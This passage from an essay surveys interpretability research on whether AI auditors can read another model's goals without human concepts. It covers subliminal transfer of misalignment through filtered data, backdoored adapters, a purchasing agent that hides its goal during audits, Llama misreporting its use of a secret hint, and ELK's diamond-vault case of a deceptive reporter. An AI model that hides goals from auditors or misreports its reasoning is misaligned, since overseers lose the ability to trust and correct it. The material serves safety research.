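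A company that only wants to decide whether to install an adapter can reject a suspicious one without learning what it does. Premise 4 is plausible for this kind of decision, although people still decided which adapters counted as poisoned. Backdoored adapters are also an unusually easy case, because the change comes in a separate file. *Token-Level Generalization* notes that this method can't be used once someone has merged the adapter into the model's weights and the change can no longer be recovered. A goal that developed during ordinary training would be at least as hard to separate out.

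### Translation between models

Machine readers may also need to use what they know about one network to read another. *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (Jha, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) showed that part of this is possible without labels or even shared examples. The paper studied embedding models, which turn a whole text into one list of numbers. The models GTE and GTR both produce lists of 768 numbers, but their lists for the same text have an average cosine similarity of only 0.04, where 1 means the lists point in the same direction and 0 means they are at right angles.

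The obvious way to build a translator is to run both models on the same texts and fit a map between the results. Jha and colleagues' system, vec2vec, instead gets a million embeddings from each model, all of different texts. It learns to convert them into a shared space and out again, and its training has three main requirements:

- A second network should be unable to distinguish translated embeddings from real ones.
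- An embedding translated to the other model's space and back should return to where it started.
- Texts that were similar before translation should be similar afterwards.

In much the same way, someone could line up two maps of a country with no place names on either by matching the coastlines.

Translating from GTE to GTR raised the average similarity to 0.75, and the correct embedding was the closest of 8,192 candidates 91 percent of the time. Across all the pairs of text models in the main test, this figure ranged from 82 to 100 percent. The translators, trained on questions and passages from Wikipedia, did much worse on medical records, where the figure for GTE to GTR was 12 percent. Translating into CLIP, a model trained partly on images, succeeded between 0 and 35 percent of the time. With 50,000 GTE embeddings instead of a million, the translator still found the right match 81 percent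 of the time, but with 10,000 it almost always failed.

The results support a stronger form of the Platonic representation hypothesis for text models. Human concepts play no part in the translation, but people use them to interpret the result. To work out which diseases a medical record mentioned, Jha and colleagues embedded the names of diseases and checked which were closest to the record's translated embedding. So vec2vec moves an unfamiliar embedding into a space that people already have tools to interpret, but it doesn't interpret the embedding. The embeddings it translates also summarize what a text is about, and may contain very little about what a model is trying to do.

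Researchers can move probes between language models in a similar way. In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026), the researchers ran two models on the same neutral text, with no concept labels, and fitted a map from each model's activations to the other's. Suppose model B's activations predict model A's through h_A ≈ M h_B + b, and someone has trained a probe w on model A. Its reading is

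w · h_A ≈ w · (M h_B + b) = (Mᵀw) · h_B + w · b

The last term is a constant that only shifts the threshold, so Mᵀw can be used directly as a probe for model B. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) proves that an exact transfer exists when two models share a space of concepts and satisfy certain other conditions.

In practice the maps are approximate. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) used probes that predict which steps in a model's reasoning are important. The mapped activations had an average cosine similarity of at least 0.98 with the real ones, yet the probes transferred better between two DeepSeek models than between models from different families. The families may represent importance differently, or the map may miss the part of the activation that the probe uses. A similarity of 0.98 leaves about 4 percent of an activation's squared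 length unaccounted for, and a property could lie mostly in that 4 percent. A transferred probe also applies to model B whatever concept people trained it to detect in model A.

Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful Activation Verbalization*, trained a model to read activations from other model families. An adapter converts an activation from Llama-3.1-8B or Mistral-Small-24B into 64 vectors that Qwen3-4B, a smaller model, can accept in place of words. Qwen then tries to reconstruct the text that produced the activation, and another model answers questions using only this reconstruction. After several rounds of training that rewarded informative reconstructions, Qwen scored 0.624 out of 1 on Llama's activations, compared with 0.608 when Llama read its own. Qwen scored 0.638 on Mistral's activations, compared with 0.587 when Mistral read its own. Evidently, a model can read activations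 well even when they come from a different, larger model.

Qwen's output is still text, but one model's activations are converted into vectors that another can use before any words appear. As scores rose with reward training, the text became less readable, and the share of Qwen's reconstructions from Llama that consisted largely of repeated phrases grew from 1.5 percent to 37 percent. The questions concerned passages of at most 64 tokens, so the experiment shows that one model family can recover the content of text another has processed, but not that it can recover the other's goals.

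### A trait that passes through numbers

Models can use information in data that people can't see, as Cloud, Le and colleagues (2026) showed in *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, published in *Nature*. They told a "teacher" model, OpenAI's small GPT-4.1 nano, that it loved owls, and asked it to continue sequences of random numbers. They discarded any answer that contained anything other than numbers and basic punctuation, then used 10,000 of the remaining answers to train a "student", a second copy of GPT-4.1 nano that had never been told it loved owls. The student named the owl as its favourite animal 12 percent of the time before training and more than 60 percent of the time afterwards. Students trained on numbers from a teacher without the owl instruction showed no comparable change. Cloud and colleagues call the effect subliminal learning.

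More dangerous traits can also be transferred this way. Cloud and colleagues trained a larger model, GPT-4.1, to write insecure code, which is known to make a model misbehave much more widely. They then had it generate numbers and removed 34 numbers with bad associations, such as 666. A student trained on the rest gave misaligned answers to neutral questions almost 10 percent of the time, compared with 0 percent for the original GPT-4.1 and less than 1 percent for students of well-behaved teachers. A student trained instead on correct solutions to school mathematics problems, filtered for any sign of misalignment, gave misaligned answers about 8 percent of the time.

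The numbers do not seem to contain a message that any AI could read. Student models reliably picked up a preference only if they had the same starting model as the teacher. The one exception was GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, which passed preferences to each other, but an OpenAI developer has reportedly said that they began from the same initial weights.

Cloud and colleagues prove a theorem that helps explain this, and a model with two weights illustrates the idea. Suppose the model's preference for owls is w₁ + 2w₂, so training it to prefer owls pushes the weights in the direction (1, 2). Its output on any other input (x₁, x₂) is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. The teacher and student start with the same weights, and owl training then adds (1, 2) to the teacher's. On the input (3, 1), which has nothing to do with owls, the teacher's output is now 1 × 3 + 2 × 1 = 5 higher than the student's. Training the student to imitate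 the teacher on this input moves the student's weights in proportion to 5 × (3, 1). A small step might add (0.15, 0.05), which raises the student's preference for owls by 0.15 + 2 × 0.05 = 0.25. The increase is always proportional to the square of the gap in output, so no input can make it negative.

If the student had started with different weights, most of the gap between it and the teacher would come from that difference. Imitation would then mainly pull the student towards the teacher's starting point, which has no particular preference for owls. The theorem explains only part of what happened, because it covers a single small training step in any network, while the experiments used many steps and filtered the data.

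### Why acquiring a trait is different from knowing about it

In subliminal learning, a student model trained on the outputs of a teacher that likes owls comes to like owls too. The student can acquire this preference without knowing that the teacher has it, so the result doesn't prove that one AI can read another's goals without human concepts.

Cloud and colleagues tested something close to this distinction. Training a model on the numbers could transfer the trait, but when they put the same numbers in the prompt instead, the model's choice of animal did not reliably change. When they asked a model to identify the trait behind the data, it did no better than chance.

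An auditor needs to know a system's goal to predict what the system will do or decide whether to trust it. Acquiring the same goal doesn't help with either, and an auditor that became misaligned by training on a misaligned model's output would be worse at its job. The auditor could instead train a disposable copy on that output and study the copy, but the copy would be a second network with an unknown trait. The researchers detected the love of owls only because they already knew to ask about favourite animals.

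The copy might also acquire a different trait. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that a teacher told to prefer emerald can increase a student's preference for green more than its preference for emerald. In *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*, Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues (2026) compared teachers told to love cats with teachers told to hate them. Students of the cat-loving teachers named a cat as an animal they loved 42 percent of the time, and students of the cat-hating teachers did so 39 percent of the time, compared with 8 percent for the original model. The students had mostly picked up the topic and not the teacher's attitude to it, and an auditor who can't tell whether a system is pursuing something or avoiding it has not inferred its goal. This wasn't true of every trait, since students of a teacher that hated crimson rarely called it their favourite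 colour, while students of one that loved it often did.

The effect may also be fragile. In the open models that Nief, Fu and colleagues tested for *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026), it disappeared when they trained all the weights instead of a LoRA adapter. It also depended on the prompt. In one test, a student named the target animal, the wolf, 50.4 percent of the time with the system prompt used in training and 12.9 percent of the time with no system prompt. Cloud and colleagues' main results came from OpenAI's training service, whose methods are not public, so it's unclear whether the same explanation applies to them.

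### Finding a trait that nobody has named

An auditor can sometimes identify a subliminal trait from the change in the student's weights. Amjith and colleagues project this change onto the model's vocabulary to see which words it promotes, a method they call a weight lens. It identified the trait of nearly every student. The method needs no labelled examples, but it does need a suitable word for the trait, because the vocabulary is its list of possible answers.

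In *Defence against the dark arts of distillation*, Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026) developed STIFLE, a method that finds the trait without labels or a vocabulary. They have one teacher generate datasets for several tasks and train a separate copy of the same starting model on each. A trait that the teacher puts into every dataset should change all the copies by a similar amount, while the skills needed for each task should vary.

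Suppose the changes for four datasets are 1.1, 1.1, 0.9 and 0.9 along the direction of the trait, and 10, 2, 10 and 2 along the direction of some skill. The average change is 1 for the trait and 6 for the skill, so it mostly reflects the skill. The variances are 0.01 and 16. Dividing each average by its variance gives 100 for the trait and 0.375 for the skill, so the trait now dominates. With many directions, the same step is û ∝ S⁻¹Δ̄, where Δ̄ is the average change and S is the covariance matrix of the changes.

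On Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with seven new tasks, STIFLE recovered the direction of the animal preferences. Removing that direction suppressed the preferences with almost no effect on task performance. This is close to what premise 4 describes, because STIFLE isolates something important about a network without using any human concept of it. But STIFLE always returns a direction, even if there is no trait to find. To learn what the direction does, Egan and colleagues amplify it until the model mentions the animal in answers to unrelated questions and a person can recognise it.

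The method assumes that the trait doesn't help with the tasks. Egan and colleagues think this is reasonable for preferences and personas, and even for misalignment. The assumption seems less safe for goals. A model that wants high scores from its graders might do better on many tasks because of that goal. If the goal mattered more on some tasks than on others, its strength would vary along with the skills, and STIFLE would have trouble separating them.

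### Predicting behaviour through a sparse layer

Steinhardt, who first made the remark about sparse features, has helped build a system that makes the role of human-legible features easier to test. In *Predictive Concept Decoders*, Huang, Choi and colleagues (2025) trained an AI assistant to predict another model's behaviour from its activations. They argue that predictions are easy to check against what the model does, so the assistant can learn from huge amounts of data without anyone labelling it. They also argue that an assistant which predicts well must have learned something true about the model's internal structure. The sparse layer gives people a way to find out what it has learned.

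The assistant consists of an encoder and a decoder. The encoder compares each activation of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with 32,768 learned directions and keeps the 16 that match best. The decoder, an adapted copy of Llama, receives those 16 and no other information about the activation. In the first stage of training, Llama processes a passage of web text and the decoder has to predict the words that follow. In the second stage, the decoder learns to answer questions about what Llama has assumed about a user, such as whether the user is married. The encoder doesn't receive the question, so it has to pass on generally useful information.

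Huang and colleagues point out that training with a human decoder would make the concepts understandable to people by design. With a machine decoder, the assistant could in principle work without the sparse layer.

Whether it would work better without the layer is an empirical question, and Huang and colleagues ran something close to the necessary comparison. They tested the full assistant, the same assistant with the layer removed after training, and a decoder called LatentQA, which has the same design and trained on the same data but never had the layer. The results varied by task:

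| Task | Effect of the sparse layer |
|---|---|
| Inferring what Llama assumed about a user's age or gender | The full assistant matched LatentQA once it had enough training data |
| Noticing a harmful request hidden in a dream story | The full assistant succeeded 50% of the time and every other method less than 30% |
| Noticing a harmful request split into three words | Removing the layer more than tripled the success rate |
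| Revealing that Llama used a secret hint | The assistant with the layer removed did best, with LatentQA a close second |
| Naming a concept that researchers injected | The full assistant eventually matched the version with the layer removed, and both beat LatentQA |

The layer clearly loses something in some cases, but the full assistant generally improved with more training, which suggests that some of the loss arose because the encoder had not yet learned what to pass on. The assistant with the layer removed also did better than LatentQA on the harmful requests, although neither had the layer during the test. Huang and colleagues suggest that training with the layer, which was added for people's benefit, improved the decoder by forcing it to attend to finer details.

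These results don't settle premise 4, partly because none of the tasks required the assistant to infer a goal. The secret hint task came closest, since Llama used the hint and then claimed to have worked out the answer by a clever trick. The layer also limits how many concepts get through, but these can still be concepts that people recognise. For example, when Llama took a user to be male, the active features included one for the name "Luis". And all the readers answered in English, so even LatentQA had to use human concepts.

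A direct test would have to deal with all three problems. Suppose researchers train many versions of the purchasing agent, each with a different goal, that all make the same choices during an audit and different ones afterwards. One version might favour a particular supplier once orders exceed a certain size. A reader would see only the activations from the audit and would have to predict which supplier each agent chose later. The researchers would compare three readers with the same decoder and training data:

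1. One that receives the full activations.
2. One that receives a sparse list of features.
3. One that receives an equally long list, limited to features that people can learn to recognise.

If the first reader predicted the later choices better than the second, the loss in accuracy would come from compression. If the second did better than the third, the loss would come from human legibility. That second result would give premise 4 real support, provided the gap did not close with more training.

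The researchers would also have to prevent the readers from succeeding by simulating the purchasing agent without inferring its goal. Huang and colleagues' decoder starts as a copy of the model it reads, so a decoder built the same way could do this. Starting the decoder from a different model family would remove this shortcut, and Zhao and colleagues' results suggest that such a decoder could still work well.

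## Whether every explanation must compress, whoever reads it

The main reply to the claim that human concepts limit interpretation is that any reader, human or machine, must compress a network to explain it, even with access to all its activations. If so, an AI auditor could do without English but would still lose detail. Three arguments support this reply: no reader can hold a network of its own size and also reason about it, nobody can predict new cases without finding regularities, and understanding something consists in compressing it. These arguments have different weaknesses, and none of them shows on its own that the compressed version will use human concepts.

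### Measuring compression

Description length is the number of bits needed to state something in a given language. For example, addition modulo 113 means adding two numbers from 0 to 112 and subtracting 113 if the total is 113 or more, so 100 + 20 = 7. A table of all the sums has 113 × 113 = 12,769 entries. Each entry is one of 113 possible numbers and takes log₂ 113, or about 6.82 bits, so the whole table takes about 87,000 bits. In a programming language where % gives the remainder after division, the rule (a+b)%113 gives every entry in the table and takes nine characters, or 72 bits.

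Most tables have no such rule. Fewer than one in a thousand can be shortened by more than ten bits, because there are far fewer short descriptions than tables.

Suppose a network has learned the sums but gets 50 of them wrong. Correcting the rule requires specifying each exception's position (13.6 bits) and the network's output there (6.8 bits), or about 1,020 bits for all 50. Under the minimum description length principle, the best description is the one with the smallest total length, counting both the rule and the corrections. A reader who doesn't need perfect accuracy can leave out the corrections and still be right about 99.6 percent of the table. Leaving them out is risky for a safety auditor, because a backdoor that affects a single sum would be one of the first details omitted.

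A third short description, which few people would have guessed, treats the numbers as angles. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) recounts how Neel Nanda and colleagues worked out in 2023 what a small network trained on such sums was doing. If the numbers 0 to 112 are spaced evenly around a clock face, they are about 3.19 degrees apart. The number 100 is at 318.6 degrees and 20 is at 63.7 degrees. Together they make 382.3 degrees, a full turn plus 22.3 degrees, which is the position of 7. The network added the angles using sines and cosines, through identities such as cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y.

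The network then scored each possible answer by the cosine of the angle between that answer and the sum. The right answer scores 1, but its neighbours score 0.998, so a tiny error could make a neighbour score higher. The network therefore repeated the calculation at several frequencies and added up the scores. At a frequency of 50, for example, neighbouring numbers are 50 places apart on the clock face, and the neighbours of the right answer score −0.94. The method would take perhaps 150 characters of code, or 1,200 bits, and anyone who remembers school trigonometry can follow it.

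Yip and colleagues studied networks that solved the same kind of sum, modulo 59, by the "pizza" method, which averages the two points on the clock face. With the numbers above, the average lies in the direction of 11.15 degrees, so the network only has to double the angle to get 22.3. Earlier researchers had confirmed that one layer does this doubling, but only by trying every input. Yip and colleagues found that the layer works like a standard way of estimating the area under a curve, with each neuron contributing one thin rectangle. This let them put a limit on the layer's error without trying all 3,481 pairs of numbers.

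The nine-character rule predicts all these networks' answers, but it would mislead anyone who wanted to know how the networks reach them. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, call an explanation behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the network, and explanatorily faithful if its intermediate steps also match the network's. Likewise, the shortest account of what an agent does could describe its goal poorly.

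### What a limited memory requires

The philosopher Daniel Wilkenfeld makes the memory argument about people in *Understanding as Compression* (2019). He reasons that whatever is in a person's head when they understand something very complicated has to fit there, so it must be simpler than the thing itself. The same seems true of machines. A reader with room for 100 billion numbers can't hold a network of 100 billion weights and still have space to reason about it. A larger reader could, but if two AIs have to audit each other, at most one of them can be larger than the other.

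But a reader doesn't have to hold the whole network in memory at once. It can leave the weights on a disk and fetch a few at a time. A program that tests a network on all 12,769 sums only has to store the current sum and the number of errors so far. It ends up with the network's exact accuracy without finding any pattern in the sums. A reader with limited memory has to keep short notes, but it can do that by leaving nearly everything out.

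No reader of any kind would have time to test a language model on every possible prompt. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^4,699 possible prompts of 1,000 tokens.

### Predicting cases nobody has tried

Someone who has memorised 12,768 of the sums can't fill in the last one unless they notice a pattern. If the table were random, the last entry could be anything. Wilkenfeld gives a related example of 22 noisy data points that roughly follow a quadratic curve. A curve with ten powers of x fits them more closely than the quadratic, but it also fits the noise, so it predicts new points less well. Wilkenfeld concedes that the more complicated curve would be better for someone who cared only about those 22 points.

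But a reader with access to the weights can predict new cases by running a copy of the network, much as Dennett's Martians simulated the stockbroker. The network learned the regularities during training, and the reader can use them without finding out what they are.

However, running a copy covers only the cases someone thinks to try. To be sure that no order would lead the company's purchasing agent to favour a particular supplier regardless of price, the auditor needs a reason that applies to all orders at once, and that reason has to rest on some regularity in how the agent works.

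The prediction argument seems the most convincing of the three, and it applies to machines as much as to people. It doesn't require the regularity to be one a person would recognise.

### Whether understanding is compression

Michael Friedman in 1974 and Philip Kitcher in 1989 argued that science produces understanding by unifying phenomena, accounting for more of them with fewer assumptions or patterns of argument. Newton's law of gravity, for example, covers falling apples, tides and planets. Wilkenfeld broadens the idea, proposing that one person understands something better than another, in a given context, to the extent that they can generate more useful information about it from a shorter accurate representation. He recalls a fellow student who memorised an entire logic proof before an exam. If the student had forgotten one step, he would have been lost, whereas a trained logician could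 have rebuilt it from general principles.

Paul Humphreys raised a damaging objection to the unification view in 1993. Logicians can replace "not", "and" and "or" with a single symbol, the Sheffer stroke, where p|q means that p and q are not both true. "Not p" becomes p|p, and "p and q" becomes (p|q)|(p|q). The resulting system is more unified than the usual one but much harder to understand.

Wilkenfeld replies that most people could only memorise such a system, and that the compression that matters is the kind a person can use. This saves the definition by making it depend on who is doing the understanding. A machine that handled the Sheffer stroke easily might understand logic in a form that people find opaque. Wilkenfeld is also describing a mental state of persons, which an auditor may not need to have. If a program can correctly decide whether to trust the purchasing agent, it makes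 little practical difference whether we say it understands the agent.

### Turning explanations into proofs

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) found a way to measure how understanding relates to compression. They trained 151 small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to pick the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. The networks were right 99.92 percent of the time on average. The researchers then wrote 102 computer-assisted proof strategies, each of which guarantees a minimum accuracy for a network. Most of a proof is a record of the computer's calculations, so they measured its length by counting arithmetic operations.

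The networks use a simple method. Each assigns weights to its four input numbers, with the weight multiplying by about 3.4 for each increase of 1 in the number, and then copies the input with the most weight.

To measure how much of this a proof uses, Gross and colleagues defined its unexplained dimensionality. This is the number of values that someone would still have to fill in by observation to describe the network's behaviour completely, assuming that the structure used in the proof is correct. A proof that tries every input uses no structure. There are 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs, and the network gives each of the 64 possible answers a score, which makes about a billion values. Other proofs leave far fewer:

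| Proof | Operations | Unexplained dimensions | Accuracy guaranteed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Try every input | 140 trillion | 1.1 billion | 99.9% |
| Check simpler inputs that stand for the rest | 34 million | 16,000 | 95.3% |
| Also treat parts of the network separately | 2 million | 8,000 | 70.2% |
| Also simplify how the network assigns weights | 4 million | 4,000 | 67.5% |
| Use a cruder version of that simplification | 2 million | 4,000 | 31.6% |

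The second proof relies on the network blending its inputs. This let Gross and colleagues show that if a network is right on certain sequences with at most three different numbers, it must also be right on sequences that mix them.

The proofs that used less understanding of the network tended to be longer. Shorter proofs generally gave weaker guarantees, because they replaced parts of the network with simplified versions and had to assume the worst about the difference. Suppose two parts of a network both depend on a setting y. When y is 1 they contribute 0 and 10, and when y is 2 they contribute 10 and 0, so the total is always 10. A proof that takes the worst case for each part separately can guarantee only 0, because it lets y be 1 for one part and 2 for the other. A trick that reduces this kind of loss doubled the third proof's guarantee, from 34.9 to 70.2 percent, at about the same length.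 Among proofs of the same length, those based on more accurate explanations gave better guarantees.

These results support the prediction argument, since a computer had to use structure in the network to make a general claim with little computation. They don't show that the structure must be familiar to people, because people devised all 102 strategies using ideas they already had.

### Larger networks

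For networks with many layers, the main obstacle is that small errors can add up. If each layer can at most double the error it receives and adds 0.01 of its own, the guaranteed limit on the error is 0.01 after one layer, 0.03 after two and 0.07 after three. After 20 layers the limit is over 10,000, which makes the guarantee worthless even if the real errors nearly always cancel out. Gross and colleagues suspect that this cancellation often has no short explanation a person could follow. They suggest settling for guarantees about typical cases, which the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, has pursued through formal explanations.

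Compact proofs have still been useful for testing explanations of small networks. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, studied networks that had learned to combine rearrangements of five objects. Two earlier teams had given different explanations of such networks, both short and plausible. Wu and colleagues couldn't get a useful guarantee of a network's accuracy from either, evidently because each left out something important. They used their own explanation, which draws on the two earlier ones, to prove an accuracy of at least 95 percent for 45 percent of the networks, three times faster than trying every input. Ayonrinde and Jaburi recommend this kind of test in a companion paper, *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), because it favors explanations that are both accurate and simple.

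So far, researchers have had to write a new proof by hand for each network and task. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) describes how to avoid this by building the proof from a crosscoder, which resembles a sparse autoencoder but uses a single list of features for many layers. The method gives a meaningful guarantee for some individual layers of a small story-writing model, but not for the whole model. Much of the error comes from features that act on the same neuron together. In a crosscoder trained with a penalty on these interactions, keeping only the most influential feature at each neuron preserved about 60 percent of a layer's performance, compared with 10 percent in an ordinary crosscoder. If an AI could write such proofs itself, the method would not require it to use features that people can name.

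Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, instead test how well sparse features stand in for a real language model when someone rewords the input. In one example, a minor substitution in a sentence about growing a pathogen changed the most active features from the biological sense of "culture" to the workplace sense. With the most disruptive single-synonym change they could find, about 11 of the 20 most active features in GPT-2's sparse autoencoder stayed the same, averaged over layers, compared with about 17 for Gemma 2. Part of the instability comes from the models themselves, since GPT-2 changed its predicted next word for 21 percent of these rewordings.

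Ladner and Althoff then calculated guaranteed limits on the error of these stand-ins, one layer at a time, because current methods can't handle a whole model. Retraining a GPT-2 autoencoder with these limits in mind cut the guaranteed maximum error by about 90 percent and the number of features used by 81 percent, so a shorter description can sometimes be more accurate. Even so, they could prove that only two or three of the top 20 features would survive every rewording they considered.

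### When compression leads to human concepts

Even if every reader has to compress a network to make general claims about it, a machine reader will end up with human concepts only if people can understand the regularities it finds. Ayonrinde and Jaburi describe explanations as compressions, but point out that reading a zip file doesn't help anyone understand the original better, even though the file is shorter. They also allow that a network might have "alien concepts", which affect what it does but which people could not understand however hard they tried.

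Ayonrinde and Jaburi's Principle of Explanatory Optimism is the conjecture that such concepts don't matter much. In its strong form, humans can understand everything important to the behaviour of an intelligence that has learned explanatory knowledge, within some class of complexity, and in its weak form, they can understand most of it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi think interpretability can succeed only if some version of the principle is true. They don't argue that it is true, and they leave it to others to define the class of complexity and look for a proof.

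Any general-purpose computer can simulate any other, and they suggest that people with enough time, notes and good explanations might similarly be able to understand any intelligence of the right class. But a computer can simulate another only if it has enough memory and time, and simulating something isn't the same as understanding it, as Dennett's Martians illustrate.

In *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026) count two sets of bits in an explanation, those needed to describe the network's parts and how they connect, and those needed to relate the parts to concepts the reader has. By this measure, a more compressed description is better only if it removes at least as many bits from the first set as it adds to the second.

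For example, suppose that one description of the purchasing agent takes 10,000 bits, plus 2,000 to explain its parts to a person. A more compressed description takes 6,000 bits, but its parts are so unfamiliar that explaining them to a person takes another 7,000. The total for a person rises from 12,000 to 13,000. If a machine reader already had similar concepts and needed only 1,000 bits to relate the parts to them, its total would be 7,000, which is less than the first description takes before any explanation.

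Gauderis and colleagues prove that compression always helps if the code for describing networks gives shorter descriptions to structures the reader can interpret more easily. They suggest choosing a code that favours features people tend to find easy, such as sparsity. They recognise that this amounts to building Explanatory Optimism into the code, and say that their theorems don't depend on the principle being true. If the principle fails for some network, the search for a shorter description of that kind will fail too.

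Some evidence supports the principle. People could follow the trigonometric method once someone had found it, and researchers often find that compressed descriptions of networks are easier to interpret. But in these cases someone succeeded in reading the network, and it is hard to draw conclusions from failures, as it was with the grandmasters.

Even if the principle is true, it doesn't follow that a machine must use human concepts. The principle implies that there is an explanation people can understand, but there may be others of similar length that they can't. Addition modulo 113 has at least two short descriptions, and a reader could use either without knowing the other.

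### How much the reader's language matters

One might hope that the choice of language makes little difference, so that a description that is short for a machine is also short for a person. Wilkenfeld says something like this about minimum description length, provided that the language is expressive enough and the data rich enough. The mathematical basis is the invariance theorem. If L_M(x) is the length of the shortest description of x in a machine's language and L_H(x) is its length in a human's, then

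L_H(x) ≤ L_M(x) + c

where c is the length of a program, written in the human's language, that translates from the machine's. The proof is short. Put the translation program in front of the machine's description, and the result is a description in the human's language. The important point is that c stays the same whatever x is.

If the numbers 0 to 112 are replaced with 113 unfamiliar symbols in a random order, the table of sums looks patternless to anyone without the key. The key takes log₂(113!), or about 612 bits, so the rule and the key together take 684 bits, far fewer than the 87,000 needed to list the table. A table of sums of three numbers takes nearly ten million bits, but its key is still 612 bits, so the key hardly matters.

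The length of the translation key matters a great deal when the message is short. Suppose a network's goal is to obtain one particular symbol. Naming the symbol takes about 7 bits for a reader who knows the code, and 619 for a reader who also needs the key. Now suppose translating a real network's features into human terms takes a million bits, and an auditor can take in only 10,000 at a time. A goal that takes 300 bits to state in the network's features will have a description of at most 1,000,300 bits in human terms, but the auditor can't use a description that long. The theorem also puts no limit on how long the translation takes to run. Gauderis and colleagues accept that standard measures of complexity describe people badly because they assume unlimited computing power. They suggest a possible improvement in epiplexity, a measure proposed in 2026 for observers with limited computing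 power.

Translation is less of a burden if the reader has to learn a network's features only once. An auditor who knew them could use them to state many goals briefly, just as a grandmaster who has learned one of AlphaZero's ideas can apply it in new positions. A machine reader might learn the features much faster, or start with similar ones, but it would still need some language of its own. Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that a network can't be read purely on its own terms, because every method brings assumptions with it. A sparse autoencoder, for instance, assumes that features are directions and that few are active at once. Any advantage a machine has over a person therefore depends on how close its language is to the network's, and two machines' languages may differ more from each other than either does from ours.

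## Translation into the reader's own concepts

Suppose the company also has a warehouse AI that aims only to keep the shelves stocked and must decide whether to rely on the purchasing agent. It inspects the agent's weights and correctly finds that the agent prefers whichever outcome most strongly activates the agent's feature 4,071. The warehouse AI has identified the goal without words or human concepts, but it can't yet tell whether that goal conflicts with keeping the shelves stocked. To find out, it must know how feature 4,071 relates to something the warehouse AI itself represents, such as deliveries or stock levels.

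This suggests that a reader may not need human concepts to find another system's goal, but must relate that goal to its own concepts before it can tell whether the two systems' goals conflict. The warehouse AI could instead run a copy of the agent and interpret only its orders, but that would fail if the agent could make empty shelves look full.

### The diamond in the vault

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) examines this kind of failure with an AI that guards a diamond in a vault. The AI's predictor takes the camera footage so far and a possible plan, and predicts what the camera will show if the AI carries out the plan. The AI then searches for plans whose predicted videos look good to people. Many plans are too complicated for people to follow. One plan might stop a thief and another might let the thief swap the diamond for a perfect fake, yet the two predicted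 videos could be identical.

If the predictor gets the video of the fake right, something inside it presumably reflects the swap. Christiano and colleagues want to extract that information with a reporter, an extra part of the network that answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" The obvious way to train the reporter is to use scenes simple enough for people to be sure of the answer.

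To show how this could go wrong, "Eliciting Latent Knowledge" supposes that the predictor and the people both reason with Bayes nets. A Bayes net is a set of variables with arrows showing which depend on which, and it specifies how observing some variables changes the probabilities of the rest. The human net has a variable for the diamond's location, with values such as "inside the vault" and "in a robber's pack". The predictor's net may lack this variable and instead record what is at each point in space.

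Training could then produce either of two reporters. A direct translator searches the predictor's points for the diamond and works out which of the human values fits. A human simulator takes only the video and the plan, works out what a person who saw them would believe, and reports that. Their answers differ only when the person would be wrong:

| What happens | What the camera shows | Direct translator: is the diamond there? | Human simulator: is the diamond there? |
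|---|---|---|---|
| The vault stops the thief | Diamond | Yes | Yes |
| The thief takes the diamond | Empty pedestal | No | No |
| The thief leaves a perfect fake | Diamond | No | Yes |

Nobody can reliably label cases like the third, so the training data includes only cases like the first two, and both reporters score perfectly on it. If the labelers make any mistakes, the human simulator scores higher because it reproduces those mistakes.

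Rewarding simplicity might favour the direct translator, since it needs only a definition of each human concept, while the human simulator needs a whole model of human reasoning. But the direct translator may eventually become the more complicated of the two, because it grows as the predictor's ontology gets larger and more distant from ours, while the human simulator's size doesn't depend on the predictor. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes another approach, which uses pairs of worlds that look the same on camera, though the diamond has been stolen in only one of them. A human simulator must give the same answer for both, so a reporter that gives different answers is not a human simulator, though it could be responding to some difference unrelated to the diamond.

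Christiano and colleagues want a method that works in the worst case, so they reject any method for which they can describe a plausible failure. They don't claim that real networks will represent the world this differently from people, and they think language models may mostly use human concepts.

They also consider giving people the predictor's own model, and this part of their argument best supports the middle position. In the worst case, that model has no variable for the diamond, and someone who adopted it could predict every image but couldn't tell whether the diamond was there. They compare this to receiving the code of a simulation that contains our whole universe. We would have every detail but would still have to find ourselves in it. They think the right correspondence might be obvious once someone found it, but they can't yet say what would make it right, and a larger memory would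 not help with this problem.

### A machine in place of the human

Suppose an AI auditor with its own ontology replaces the people who label the training scenes. The danger is that the reporter learns to predict what the auditor would believe. According to *Clarifying what ELK is trying to achieve*, the human simulator is only one of many ways a reporter could learn to reason for itself instead of translating. The failure therefore doesn't depend on the beliefs being human.

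The auditor would be harder to fool. In one of Christiano and colleagues' examples, the vault's AI corrupts a computer's memory by exploiting a fact about transistors that no person knows. An auditor that knew this fact could label the case correctly. But it would have to understand every trick the predictor understands. If it learned less about even one area, the two reporters could still give different answers in that area.

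The two machines' ontologies might also be closer to each other than to ours. A copy of the predictor could use the predictor's features without translation. However, a copy is a poor auditor if the company wants to know whether a system has a hidden goal, because the copy would have the same goal.

The auditor may not have to translate much. Christiano and colleagues ask only for clear answers to questions that the human already understands. The reporter must say that the diamond is gone, but it needn't explain how the thief took it. They even consider people who wrongly believe that miasma (bad air) causes flu. If ten guests fall ill after a party because of a virus, an AI that knows about viruses should tell these people that there was miasma, since the word refers, however badly, to whatever causes such outbreaks. It should not give that answer if someone poisoned the guests. Similarly,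 the warehouse AI could have a crude idea of what the purchasing agent wants and still learn whether the shelves will be full.

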